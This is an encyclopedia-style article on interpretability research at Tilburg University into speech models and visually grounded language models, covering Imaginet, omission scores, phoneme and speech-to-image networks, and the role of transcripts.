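# Interpretability of Speech Models and Visually Grounded Language Models at Tilburg University

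## The Tilburg research group and the speech models it studies

Interpretability research studies which properties of the input a neural network represents, where it represents them, and how they affect the output. In language research, most of this work concerns models of written text. A smaller branch studies networks that process recorded speech or learn language together with pictures, and a group at Tilburg University in the Netherlands began working on it early. Since the mid-2010s, Grzegorz Chrupała, Afra Alishahi and their students have looked for representations of speech sounds, words and syntax in these networks. Many of their tools came from research on text, so they have also had to check whether those tools measure the right thing when the input is sound.

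### The group and its partners

Chrupała, an associate professor, started from the way children pick up speech in a cluttered, noisy world with hardly any explicit teaching. Computers usually learn language from large amounts of writing instead. According to Tilburg University's *Multimodal Language Learning* page, Chrupała's lab aims to let machines learn from several kinds of signal at once, which would also help languages with little or no writing. The Netherlands eScience Center (2020) supported one such project, in which the network skips the usual first step of turning speech into text. Alishahi, listed as a full professor on Tilburg University's *Computational Cognitive Science* page, builds computational models of how people acquire language and studies how linguistic structure emerges in networks that learn from more than text.

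Several younger researchers did much of the work. Ákos Kádár's Tilburg doctoral thesis, *Learning visually grounded and multilingual representations* (2019), is about networks that connect language with images. Lieke Gelderloos, also a doctoral student, modelled word learning with a simulated learner that chooses its own input. Such learners learn faster and more robustly, according to NLP with Friends' page *Lieke Gelderloos*. Bertrand Higy worked on speech and images. *Textual Supervision for Visually Grounded Spoken Language Understanding* (Higy, Eliott and Chrupała, 2020), written with Eliott in Copenhagen, compares networks that go straight from speech to meaning with pipelines that transcribe first. Hosein Mohebbi and Gaofei Shen came later. Mohebbi studies how information flows through a network, supervised by Alishahi, Chrupała and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam, and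 visited Edinburgh in early 2024. Shen approaches speech models from linguistic theory. According to Tilburg University, the group's papers won a best paper award at the CoNLL conference in 2017 and an outstanding paper award in December 2023.

Mohebbi and Shen both did their doctoral research within InDeep (Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound), a Dutch consortium. According to InterpretingDL's *InDeep* page, it had a budget of 2 million euro from the Dutch Research Council, plus in-kind contributions from outside partners, and was planned to run from mid-2021 to mid-2026. Its principal investigators came from Tilburg, the University of Amsterdam, the Free University in Amsterdam, Groningen and Radboud University in Nijmegen. The ten partners included the telecom company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte, the research organisation TNO and the music service Chordify. They wanted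 applications such as speech recognition that adapts to non-standard accents. Because of the consortium, many of the later papers have authors at three or four universities, so "the Tilburg group" has become a loose label.

In November 2018, Chrupała and Alishahi ran the first BlackboxNLP workshop in Brussels with Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University. The three also edited its papers, the *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018). NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. According to InDeep's *Members* page, the workshop was the first official venue for analysing neural models of language. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes approaches presented there, including changing a network's input to see how its performance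 suffers and testing whether linguistic knowledge can be decoded from its intermediate layers. Chrupała co-organised the first three editions, and Mohebbi co-organised those from 2023 to 2025.

On 17 August 2025, eight InDeep researchers taught a three-hour tutorial at Interspeech, a large annual speech conference held that year in Rotterdam. According to the programme in InterpretingDL's *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025), Chrupała opened with a talk on what makes speech data difficult. Mohebbi and Shen gave two of the three main lectures, and Martijn Bentum of Radboud gave the other. The organisers thought speech technology had lagged behind computer vision and text processing in interpretability research.

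The group's 2026 paper, *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues), is the best guide to who is in Tilburg now. It gives a Tilburg affiliation for Shen, Alishahi, Chrupała and Tomas Lentz. Lentz is an assistant professor who used to work in Amsterdam. Interspeech's *Slot 3 Tutorials (15:30-18:30)* (2025) page, which introduces the tutorial's organisers, describes Mohebbi as being in the last year of his doctorate.

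### From sound to activations

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. For example, English "be" and "me" differ only in /b/ and /m/. A digital recording is a series of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second, with nothing to mark where one phoneme stops and the next begins.

Older systems, and the group's own early speech models, start from MFCC features (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) rather than those raw measurements. To compute them, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. For each slice, it measures the energy in a set of frequency bands, spaced to roughly match human hearing, and compresses the result into about a dozen numbers. These numbers capture the broad shape of the sound spectrum, which is much of what distinguishes one vowel from another. MFCC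 features are also a useful baseline. If phonemes can be identified from them as well as from a network's internal numbers, the network has added little.

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights learned in training, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations, or its representation of that input. Nearly all the research on speech models uses these activations as data.

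The two relevant designs are recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads its input in order, one slice at a time, and updates a set of activations at every step. Anything it retains from the start of a sentence must be carried in those activations to the end. A transformer processes all positions at once. In each layer, every position draws on the others in proportions that the network computes from their content, so a sound at the end of a sentence can directly influence the representation of one at the beginning.

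To study how a network represents /b/, a researcher needs to know which parts of the audio contain a /b/. A forced alignment program finds them from a recording and its transcript. It looks up how each word sounds and finds the best match between that sequence of sounds and the audio. This gives a start and end time for every phoneme or word. Shen and colleagues used an aligner called WebMAUS to label the words in their audio, and they list alignment quality among the factors that could change their results. Analysis that relies on forced alignment requires a transcript even when the model was trained without any text.

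### Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper

Most of the later experiments use three transformer models that technology companies built.

Wav2Vec2, which Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, learns from audio alone. Its first layers turn the waveform into one vector (a list of numbers) every 20 milliseconds, and each of these time steps is called a frame. During training, the program hides about half of the frames, several in a row at a time. For each hidden frame, the transformer has to pick the correct content from a set of candidates, where the wrong ones come from elsewhere in the same recording. To do this well it must use the surrounding sound, including regularities such as which phonemes tend to follow which. The base version has 12 transformer layers with 768 activations per frame and was trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. Developers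 often train it further on transcribed speech (fine-tuning) to make a speech recogniser.

HuBERT, introduced by Wei-Ning Hsu and colleagues in 2021, also trains on audio with hidden stretches, but it learns to predict a category label for each hidden frame. Before training, a clustering program groups all frames by the similarity of their MFCC features, and each group's number serves as a label. No one specifies what the groups stand for. After a first round of training, the developers cluster the frames again using the network's own activations and train it on the new, better labels. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are both self-supervised speech models, meaning that they learn by predicting hidden parts of untranscribed audio.

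OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, having trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with matching transcripts. The network's encoder processes up to 30 seconds of sound, and its decoder writes out the words piece by piece. Whisper also learned to translate speech into English and to recognise the language being spoken.

This difference in training affects how to interpret a finding. If Wav2Vec2's activations separate words, the model learned that separation from sound alone. Finding words in Whisper's activations is less surprising, because Whisper was trained to produce written words. All three models are old by 2026 standards, but Shen and colleagues chose Wav2Vec2 for their latest experiments because many earlier studies had examined it.

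### Why audio is harder to analyse than text

A text model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one vector for each token in every layer. A linguist studying a word therefore knows which vectors to examine. A speech transformer works with frames, which are arbitrary slices of time, so no vectors obviously correspond to a given word. Words are easy to find in text, but finding them in speech is still an unsolved research problem, as Chrupała (2023) points out in *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing*.

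Speech also produces many vectors. Ten seconds might contain 30 words, but Wav2Vec2 turns it into about 500 frames, and MFCC features at the usual rate into about 1,000. The same vowel can take up three frames in hurried speech and ten in slow speech. Words of different durations therefore produce different numbers of vectors, and most methods for text cannot compare them until each word is reduced to a single vector. This is usually done by pooling, such as averaging all of a word's frames, which loses the order of the sounds, so an average would have trouble telling "cat" from "tack". Shen and colleagues avoided pooling by sampling up to 15 individual frames per utterance and labelling each with the word it fell in. That keeps the analysis close to the vectors the model uses, though they concede that it may under-represent sentence-level structure.

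The last difficulty is that a recording, unlike text, combines the words with the speaker's voice and mood, the room and the microphone, and a network may represent any of these. Shen and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activations, on individual frames of Wav2Vec2. At the best layer for each task, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, both averaged over categories so that common ones do not dominate. These figures don't show that the network represents speakers more strongly than sounds, since the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of categories. But the activations clearly contain information about the speaker, so any measure of how similar two activations are will partly reflect who was talking. The activations for one word spoken by two people may be further apart than those for two different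 words spoken by the same person.

### The case for studying speech anyway

In his 2023 position paper, Chrupała argues against working only with text, even though there are reasonable grounds for doing so. People spoke long before they wrote, many languages still have no standard written form, and children learn to speak with little or no instruction but need hundreds of hours of teaching to read. Chrupała uses "spoken" to include signed languages. In his view, writing is a compressed by-product of speech, and he describes this as the consensus in linguistics while noting a dissent. Writing drops most of what intonation, rhythm, tempo and loudness convey, along with the speaker's identity and emotional state, and usually the hesitations and false starts.

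He complains that NLP has treated the by-product as the real thing. He counted papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, with "speech", "spoken" or "audio" in the title, leaving out phrases such as "part of speech". Their share has stayed below 6% since 2010. Titles are a crude measure, and speech researchers have their own conferences, but he objects to that separation too. He then argues that what researchers learn about language from text need not hold for speech, which is the important step for interpretability.

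Some of the evidence available at the time went against him. In a 2021 benchmark for spoken language models, systems trained on text beat the speech models on three of four measures, often by wide margins. Chrupała attributes this partly to the noise and variability of speech and partly to the benchmark, which tests skills such as recognising words and judging grammar but gives no credit for handling pitch or tempo. That is plausible, but showing it would require a benchmark that gives such credit. He also notes that speech becomes much easier to learn from when the network receives images along with the sound, as the group's own early models did.

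*Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models* (de Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema, December 2025) made a similar appeal to linguists. It replied to an article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald on what linguistics can gain from language models, which had covered only text models. De Heer Kloots and her colleagues object that text and speech pose different problems. "Sun" and "son" are spelled differently but sound the same. "Do you like coffee or tea?" is ambiguous in writing, but a speaker's intonation shows whether the answer should be yes or no, or one of the two drinks. Text models also receive language already divided into word-like units, so they cannot show how listeners get from continuous sound to units. They argue that speech models can, and they interpret existing studies as showing that such models learn linguistic patterns without the predefined symbolic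 categories that earlier neural models of speech assumed. Several of the studies they cite are from Tilburg. The three work in Amsterdam but are connected to the Tilburg group through InDeep, which Zuidema leads, and the Rotterdam tutorial, which de Heer Kloots helped teach.

### Four kinds of analysis

For the tutorial's reading list, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, in *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, sorted the research on speech models into four kinds:

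- Behavioural analyses look for systematic patterns in a model's output and relate them to properties of the input, such as noise or grammaticality.
- Representational analyses describe how a model's activations are structured across its layers and how well they line up with features that people can interpret.
- Importance scoring measures how much each stretch of the input matters, either to the model's internal representations or to its final output.
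- Causal analyses identify the features and components that make a difference to what the model does.

The list, which its compilers say is incomplete, has thirty representational studies and only five causal ones. Most of the Tilburg work is also representational, though it has included importance scoring since 2023. A probe can show that information about phonemes is available in a layer, but it cannot show whether the model uses that information.

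## What networks learn from written sentences paired with pictures

The Tilburg group developed its first methods on written captions, where the words are already separate. A researcher can remove one word, or shuffle all the words, and measure how the network's activations change.

### Imaginet

*Learning language through pictures* (Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi, 2015) introduced Imaginet, a visually grounded model that learns from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with several captions each. A separate network, already trained to recognise objects, turns each photograph into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and Imaginet learns to predict that vector from a caption.

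It has two recurrent networks, called pathways, that read the caption word by word in parallel. The visual pathway predicts the image vector after the last word. The textual pathway is a language model that predicts the next word at every position. Both use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which compute each new activation as a weighted mix of the old one and a candidate computed from the current word. The network learns how much of each to use, so it can keep information from early in the sentence. Each pathway has 1,024 activations and its own weights, but they share one table of word vectors, so both tasks shape those vectors.

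Training minimises a combined error, α × (word error) + (1 − α) × (image error), with α set to 0.1. Setting α to 0 switches off the textual pathway, so the network learns from pictures alone, and setting it to 1 switches off the visual pathway, so it learns from text alone.

Learning from both pictures and text gave the best word vectors. Chrupała and colleagues compared the similarity between the vectors for pairs of words with human ratings of those pairs. On the MEN benchmark of 3,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.63 for the full model, 0.57 with pictures alone and 0.53 with text alone. A linear regression that predicted the image from word counts had a correlation of 0.23.

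They also shuffled the words in the captions and checked whether the model still ranked the right photograph among the five best matches. It did so much less often than with the original captions, even when it had learned from pictures alone. That version never had to predict a word, so it can only have learned about word order from how order relates to what is in the picture. One caption described a variety of kitchen utensils hanging from a board. In the original order, the model treated "kitchen" as a modifier of "utensils", but after shuffling, "kitchen" became the main topic. Shuffled captions are unlike anything in the training data, though, which alone may account for some of the drop.

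### Omission scores

Shuffling shows that order matters somewhere in the sentence, but not which words the network relies on. For that, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the omission score. They run a sentence S through the network and record the activations at the end, h(S). Then they remove word i, run the shortened sentence through and compare the two vectors:

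omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h(S), h(S without word i))

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a word whose removal changes nothing scores 0.

In an invented example, a network with two activations instead of 1,024 might give (3, 4) for "the black dog is running" and (4, 3) for the sentence without "black". Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and "black" scores 0.04. If removing "dog" gives (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.60 and "dog" scores 0.40, which means that the network's summary of the sentence depends much more on "dog" than on "black".

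Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, developed a similar approach for text-only models at about the same time, erasing hidden units and parts of word vectors as well as whole words.

Kádár and colleagues scored the words in the captions of 5,000 photographs that Imaginet had not seen in training. In "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", "baby" and "bed" scored high in the visual pathway, and "laptop" scored lower. The best-matching photograph for the full caption showed a baby on a bed with a laptop. Removing "baby" from the caption changed the best match to a photograph of a man lying on a bed.

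Across all captions, the visual pathway was most sensitive to nouns, less to adjectives and still less to verbs, and it hardly reacted to most function words. The textual pathway's sensitivity was more even across word types, and it was more sensitive than the visual pathway to determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs. Among grammatical functions, the visual pathway was more sensitive to subjects, direct objects, adjectival modifiers and numerals, while the textual pathway was more sensitive to determiners, auxiliaries, conjunctions and possessives.

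Most of these results are expected given the two tasks, and Kádár and colleagues treat them as a check that the method works. The low scores for verbs are more surprising, since a caption's verb describes what is happening in the scene. These scores suggest that predicting still images is a poor way to learn verbs.

To see whether sharing word vectors with the visual pathway had affected the textual one, they trained a separate language model without any pictures. This model and the textual pathway were very similar, but the textual pathway gave slightly more weight to content words, perhaps because of the shared vectors.

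### How much word order matters

A noun could have a high omission score because of which word it is, regardless of its position. To test this, Kádár and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict a word's omission score from the word itself, its position and its grammatical function. They used 100,000 words to fit the regressions and the remaining 160,000 or so to test them. For comparison, they trained a sum-of-words model, which predicts the image from the sum of the caption's word vectors and so cannot represent word order. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that each regression explains.

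| Model | Word only | Word and position | Word and function | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of words | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Separate language model | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
| Textual pathway | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| Visual pathway | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |

A word's position matters a lot in the two language models, because the last few words are the most useful for predicting the next one. In the visual pathway, grammatical function adds slightly more than position. Kádár and colleagues interpret this as a hint that the pathway captures syntax beyond word order.

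Position and function together raise the visual pathway's R² by only 0.033, and they raise it by 0.016 in the sum-of-words model, which ignores word order. Kádár and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to words in the test portion that were not in the data used to fit the regression. If so, about half of the visual pathway's gain might have a similar cause. They also suggest that the visual pathway may encode further structure, because its scores are the hardest of the four to predict. That is possible, but a third of the variation in the sum-of-words model is also unexplained, and that model encodes no such structure. A word's score also depends on the other words in the caption, which the regressions leave out.

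Individual words give clearer evidence. "Baby", "dog", "zebra" and four other nouns scored high as the subject or head of a sentence and low as the second item in a pair, like "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". Nouns usually scored low as modifiers, like "clock" in "clock tower", but the preprint of the same paper (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) discusses two exceptions. "Water" scored high, probably because it changes the picture so much in phrases like "water skiing" and "water balloon". "Zebra" also scored high, but the automatic parser had often mislabelled it as a modifier in phrases such as "zebra browsing", where it is the subject, so the network's scores fitted the correct analysis better than the parser's labels did.

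The visual pathway also gave extra weight to the first words of a caption. This helps it predict the picture because captions tend to begin with the main object, as in "two zebras are grazing in tall grass on a savannah". It gave relatively high weight to the last word too, possibly because recurrent networks tend to favour recent input.

Much larger models than the small networks of 2015 also make weak use of word order. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text using transformers. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that models of this kind favour early words, and that putting copies of "This is a photo." in front of a caption makes them worse at finding the right image. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp", and found that the text vector for a pair is close to the sum of the vectors for its two words, though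 word pairs are a weak test of grammar. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces the weak use of word order to the matching between text and images.

### Does deleting a word distort its score?

Removing "baby" from the example leaves "a sits on a bed laughing", which nobody would write. The activations may change because the input is strange rather than because "baby" was important.

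*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes how deleting words to measure their importance could mislead. Suppose a program for judging film reviews labels every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then flip the result, so almost every word would look important, while no word in a negative review would. Harbecke and Alt instead replace the word with likely substitutes from a language model and average the results. They compared the two methods on three tasks, using versions of a transformer called RoBERTa. The average correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and only 0.25 for judging grammaticality. This shows that the choice of method matters, but not that replacement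 is right, since it compares a word with plausible alternatives rather than with its absence.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, compared importance scores with human sentiment labels. Words that people had marked as neutral scored 0.175 on average when overwritten with a blank padding symbol, which is not quite deletion, and 0.053 when replaced with likely words. Using the padding symbol thus made unimportant words look more important than they were.

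In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) add that a network has never learned how to treat such inputs, so its response partly reflects its random starting weights. Their remedy is to also train the network on sentences with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Kádár and colleagues trained Imaginet only on ordinary captions.

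The objection is most serious for the language models, because their sensitivity to determiners and prepositions is what we would expect if the scores reflected broken grammar. It explains less about the visual pathway. Removing "on" from "sits on a bed" also breaks the sentence, yet the visual pathway hardly reacts to prepositions, so broken grammar alone can't explain its preference for nouns. Loss of meaning could also explain why the photograph changes from a baby to a man. The finding about grammatical function is less certain, because removing a subject may disrupt a sentence more than removing a noun elsewhere.

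*Noiser* (2025) still warns that even minor changes to a text can take a language model outside the range of inputs it was trained on, and silencing part of a recording raises the same concern. Value zeroing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced, avoids this problem by leaving the input intact and changing one component inside the network.

### Phonemes instead of words

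Imaginet receives captions already split into words, but a child has to find the words. In *From phonemes to images*, Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016) gave a network a task closer to the child's. They used a speech synthesis program to convert the MS-COCO captions into phonemes, then removed the spaces, stress marks and pauses. The network received each caption as an unbroken string of phonemes and again had to predict the image vector.

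The phoneme network had three GRU layers with 1,024 activations each, and each layer took the output of the one below as input. Three layers worked better than the other depths tried. The network ranked the right photograph among the top five of 5,000 for 18.0% of captions, compared with 20.5% for a similar network that received words and 15.8% for a sum-of-words model, which ignores word order.

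Gelderloos and Chrupała then made the same measurements on each layer:

| Measurement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of word-boundary prediction | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Correlation with edit distance | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| The same, frequent words only | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

For the first row, they trained a probe to decide from the activations at each phoneme whether a word ended there. Always answering "no" would be right 71% of the time. Layer 1, the lowest, did best, but a probe that received only pairs of neighbouring phonemes reached 0.87, and one that received sequences of up to four reached 0.95. A layer that only kept some information about the last two phonemes could therefore do about as well as layer 1. They also had no untrained baseline, so it is unclear how much of this information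 came from training.

The other rows use the word pairs from MEN. Edit distance is the number of phonemes one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another, here divided by the length of the longer word. The correlations with edit distance are negative because words that sound alike have similar activations. This effect weakens from layer 1 to layer 3, while agreement with human judgements of meaning grows. The lower layers mostly encode form and the top layer mostly meaning. The top layer still encodes some form, since its correlation with edit distance is −0.15, compared with only −0.08 for the human ratings.

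The layers also differ in how strongly they reflect earlier parts of a caption. For each caption, Gelderloos and Chrupała found the caption with the most similar activations in each layer and located the phonemes that the two shared. These phonemes were on average 12.1 positions from the end of the caption in layer 1 and 16.8 in layer 3. For example, the nearest neighbour of "A metallic bench on a path in the park" was a caption about a man riding a bicycle "on a path in a park" in layer 1, and one about a stone park bench in layer 3.

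Hermans and Schrauwen had found in 2013 that higher layers of recurrent networks trained on written characters work over longer spans. The Tilburg paper added linguistic measurements, repeated at each layer, in a network that learns from pictures. In his 2021 survey of the field, *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, Chrupała writes that these analyses "pre-figured" later work on neural models of language and speech. The network was small, with a quarter as many layers as the transformer in the base version of Wav2Vec2, and its input had almost none of the variation of recorded speech. Gelderloos and Chrupała named the speech signal itself as the next step.

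## What networks learn from speech paired with pictures

Soon after the phoneme experiments, the Tilburg group built a network that learned from spoken captions and the photographs they describe, without transcripts or word boundaries (Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi, 2017, *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*). They then looked in each layer for information about a caption's form and meaning.

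### The 2017 network

Imaginet and the phoneme network predicted an image vector from a caption. The 2017 network instead has one branch for speech and one for pictures, and both produce vectors in a shared space. The speech branch works in five steps:

1. A program converts the recording into MFCC features, with 12 numbers for the spectrum of each slice and one for its overall energy. For human speech, it adds numbers for how fast these are changing.
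2. A convolutional layer combines six neighbouring slices at a time, then moves on by two or three slices and does the same again. Its main purpose is to shorten the sequence. Ten seconds of audio, or 1,000 slices, becomes about 500 or 330 time steps.
3. Four or five recurrent highway layers read the shortened sequence in order. They resemble the GRU layers of the earlier networks, but they update their activations twice at each time step.
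4. A small extra network gives each time step a score and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The branch multiplies the top layer's activations by these weights and adds them up over time. This attention-weighted average lets some moments of the caption count more than others.
5. The branch scales the resulting vector to length 1. This is the utterance vector.

The picture branch is simpler. As in Imaginet, a pretrained network, here VGG-16, turns each picture into a vector. A linear map then projects this vector into the shared space, and the result is scaled to length 1. Training changes only the linear map in this branch.

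Training brings each caption closer to its own photograph than to others. Let d(u, i) be the distance between utterance u and image i, defined as 1 minus the cosine of their vectors. For each matching pair, the loss is

Σ max(0, α + d(u, i) − d(u′, i)) + Σ max(0, α + d(u, i) − d(u, i′))

The first sum runs over captions u′ that describe other pictures, and the second over pictures i′ that the caption does not describe. The margin α sets how much closer a matching pair has to be than a mismatched one.

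Suppose α is 0.2, the value in a later version of the network, and a caption lies at distance 0.30 from its photograph. If a wrong caption lies at distance 0.40 from the same photograph, its term is max(0, 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.40) = 0.10. The right caption is closer, but by less than α, so training keeps increasing the difference between the two distances. A wrong caption at distance 0.65 gives max(0, −0.15) = 0 and has no effect.

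This loss rewards the network only for information that helps tell pictures apart. The speaker's voice doesn't help, because any speaker may describe any picture. A network that learns the task well should therefore discard much of what makes audio hard to analyse.

### Spoken captions and retrieval scores

The network learned from two collections. David Harwath and James Glass released one of them, the Flickr8K Audio Caption Corpus, in 2015. It has 8,000 photographs of everyday situations with five captions each, which 183 crowd workers read aloud without seeing the pictures. Harwath and Glass ran a speech recogniser on the recordings and discarded those in which it missed more than 40% of the words. The recordings total about 46 hours according to Chrupała's survey, but about 34 according to two other Tilburg papers. Some workers had forgotten to switch off the microphone, so Chrupała and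 colleagues cut all recordings at ten seconds.

The group made the second collection, Synthetically Spoken COCO, by running the MS-COCO captions through Google's text-to-speech program. According to the survey, it has 616,767 captions for 123,287 photographs, totaling 601 hours of speech. It uses a single voice, with no background noise, hesitations or changes of tempo.

To test the network, Chrupała and colleagues ranked the held-out photographs by their distance from each spoken caption. They also trained networks on the written captions, split into words. The table shows how often the correct photograph ranked in the top one, five or ten, and its median rank.

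| Captions | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K, human speech | 5.5% | 16.3% | 25.3% | 48 |
| Flickr8K, written | 12.7% | 36.4% | 49.4% | 11 |
| COCO, synthetic speech | 11.1% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 13 |
| COCO, written | 16.9% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 8 |

Harwath and Glass's own model had reached 17.9% in the top ten on Flickr8K, although forced alignment had cut its input into words. The Tilburg network did better without that help, but scored far below the network given written captions. The gap was smaller on COCO, which Chrupała and colleagues attribute to the larger collection and the cleaner speech. The experiment can't show which of the two mattered more. Scores on Flickr8K rose quickly afterwards, and by 2021 the best speech network in Chrupała's survey reached 40.2% in the top ten.

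The speech network did better than the text network on some captions. One caption mentioned a yellow and white "birtd". The text network had no useful vector for the misspelled word and chose an irrelevant picture, but the speech network ranked the right one first, presumably because the synthetic voice said something close to "bird". The speech network also did better on very long captions. For one 36-word caption, it ranked the right picture 2nd, while the text network ranked it 470th. Chrupała and colleagues suspect that attention weights, which the text network lacked, helped the speech network pick out the important parts.

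### Separating form from meaning

For each caption, Chrupała and colleagues took the average of the MFCC features over time, the average activations of each recurrent layer, and the final utterance vector. They used these vectors in four tests. Two concern only the caption's form, one concerns its meaning, and one compares form and meaning directly.

In the first test, a linear regression predicted the length of the utterance. The best layer was layer 2 for synthetic speech, and layers 3 and 4 for human speech. The final utterance vector did worse in both cases, which makes sense because the length of a caption has little to do with the picture. The duration of the recording predicted length better than any layer did for synthetic speech, but some layers did better than duration for human speech. People pause and talk at different speeds, so this suggests that those layers reflect how much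 was said and not just how long it took.

The second test was whether a caption contained a given word. The probe received the caption's vector and MFCC features of the word, spoken by the synthetic voice. Half of the words were in the caption, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy peaked at 79% in layer 4 for synthetic speech and at 65% in layer 3 for human speech. It was again lower for the utterance vector. The result for human speech is modest, though the probe had to detect one word from a vector averaged over the whole caption.

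For the third test, Chrupała and colleagues used SICK, a text dataset of sentence pairs, mostly based on captions, with human ratings of how related the two sentences are. They synthesised the sentences as speech, ran them through the COCO network and computed the cosine between each pair's vectors. They then correlated these cosines with the human ratings and with edit similarity, which depends on how many letters one must change to turn one sentence into the other.

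The correlation with edit similarity rose and then fell. The correlation with human ratings rose up to layer 4 and dropped in layer 5, the top layer. Chrupała and colleagues suspected that the top layer had become specialised in COCO captions. To check this, they compared the speech network with the text network on held-out COCO captions, and the agreement kept rising up to the top layer. This supports their explanation, although both networks had been trained on the same captions and pictures, so their results could match each other without matching human ratings.

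The last test used 34 pairs of words that sound the same but differ in meaning and spelling, such as "sail" and "sale". A probe predicted from a caption's vector which of the two words the caption contained, and its accuracy generally rose in higher layers. The probe separated "sail" from "sale" and "pears" from "pairs" very accurately, but it failed completely on "peeking" and "peaking". Nearly every "peaking" in the captions was a misspelling of "peeking", so the two rarely differed in meaning.

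Overall, information about form peaks in the lower or middle layers, while information about meaning mostly keeps growing towards the top. This pattern, already seen in the phoneme network, also held for actual sound. A companion study by Alishahi, Marie Barking and Chrupała looked for phonemes in the same speech network.

The tests for meaning are more confounded than the tests for form. Many of the sentence pairs in SICK were made by editing captions, so sentences with related meanings often share words, and a network that only recognised words would also agree with the human ratings to some extent. The homonym probe received an average over the whole caption, so it could have relied on words like "boat" even if the network had not interpreted "sail". The study also had no untrained baseline. In his survey, Chrupała concedes that it is unclear how much of the semantic information in such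 networks comes from learning.

### What transcripts add

A network trained only on sound and pictures has no built-in bias toward treating language as a small set of recurring symbols. Chrupała (2018), in *Symbolic inductive bias for visually grounded learning of spoken language*, tested whether training with transcripts could add one. He replaced the highway layers with GRUs, which run faster, and alternated between training the network to match spoken captions with photographs and training it to match speech with its transcript. The two tasks shared the lower layers of the speech branch. After training, the network could find pictures from speech alone.

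With the second task, the share of Flickr8K captions with the right picture in the top ten rose from 21.8% to 27.9% on the validation set. When Chrupała took the transcribed speech from LibriSpeech audiobooks instead, leaving all the captions without transcripts, the share was 28.0%. He concludes that transcripts steer the network towards a more symbol-like representation, since the audiobooks should have helped more than the captions if the transcripts had helped mainly by supplying more data. A third task, matching transcripts with pictures, added almost nothing.

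The activations changed as this explanation predicts. A probe identified the speaker from the picture-matching vector with 29.7% accuracy when the network had learned from pictures alone, but with only 10.1% after the transcript task. Accuracy at identifying phonemes from the shared layers rose from 52.8% to 57.8% in the version with all three tasks. That gain looks small given that an untrained network reached 48.6%.

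If transcripts are available, though, one could simply train a speech recogniser and pass its output to a text network. Higy and colleagues compared this pipeline with networks that use transcripts only as a training aid. On Flickr8K, the right picture was in the top ten for:

- 41.6% of captions without any transcripts
- 45.1% with Chrupała's matching task
- 56.9% when the second task was to write out the transcript
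- 64.2% with the pipeline
- 70.2% when the text network received the correct written captions

The network that learned to write transcripts did better than the pipeline only with less than about 1.3 hours of transcribed speech, and with so little it was hardly better than a network trained without transcripts. When Japanese translations replaced the English transcripts, the network with translation as a second task reached 39.4%, compared with 34.7% for the best pipeline. This matters for languages without a standard writing system, whose speakers may find it easier to provide translations than transcripts.

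Higy and colleagues point out that read captions favour the pipeline. A transcript leaves out intonation, but people reading short captions aloud probably convey little with it. Even so, the result shows that much of the difficulty lies in turning sound into words, since a network given the words has little trouble with the rest.

### Learning from a children's cartoon

Captions describe what is in the picture, but parents often talk about things the child can't see, such as yesterday's visit or tomorrow's dinner. Everyday speech also has regularities unrelated to meaning. For example, a person's voice tends to occur with that person's face. In *Learning English with Peppa Pig*, Nikolaus (Aix-Marseille University), Alishahi and Chrupała (2022) wanted data with these properties, so they chose a British cartoon for young children. Its characters chat, often about things that are not on screen,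 and a narrator occasionally describes the scene.

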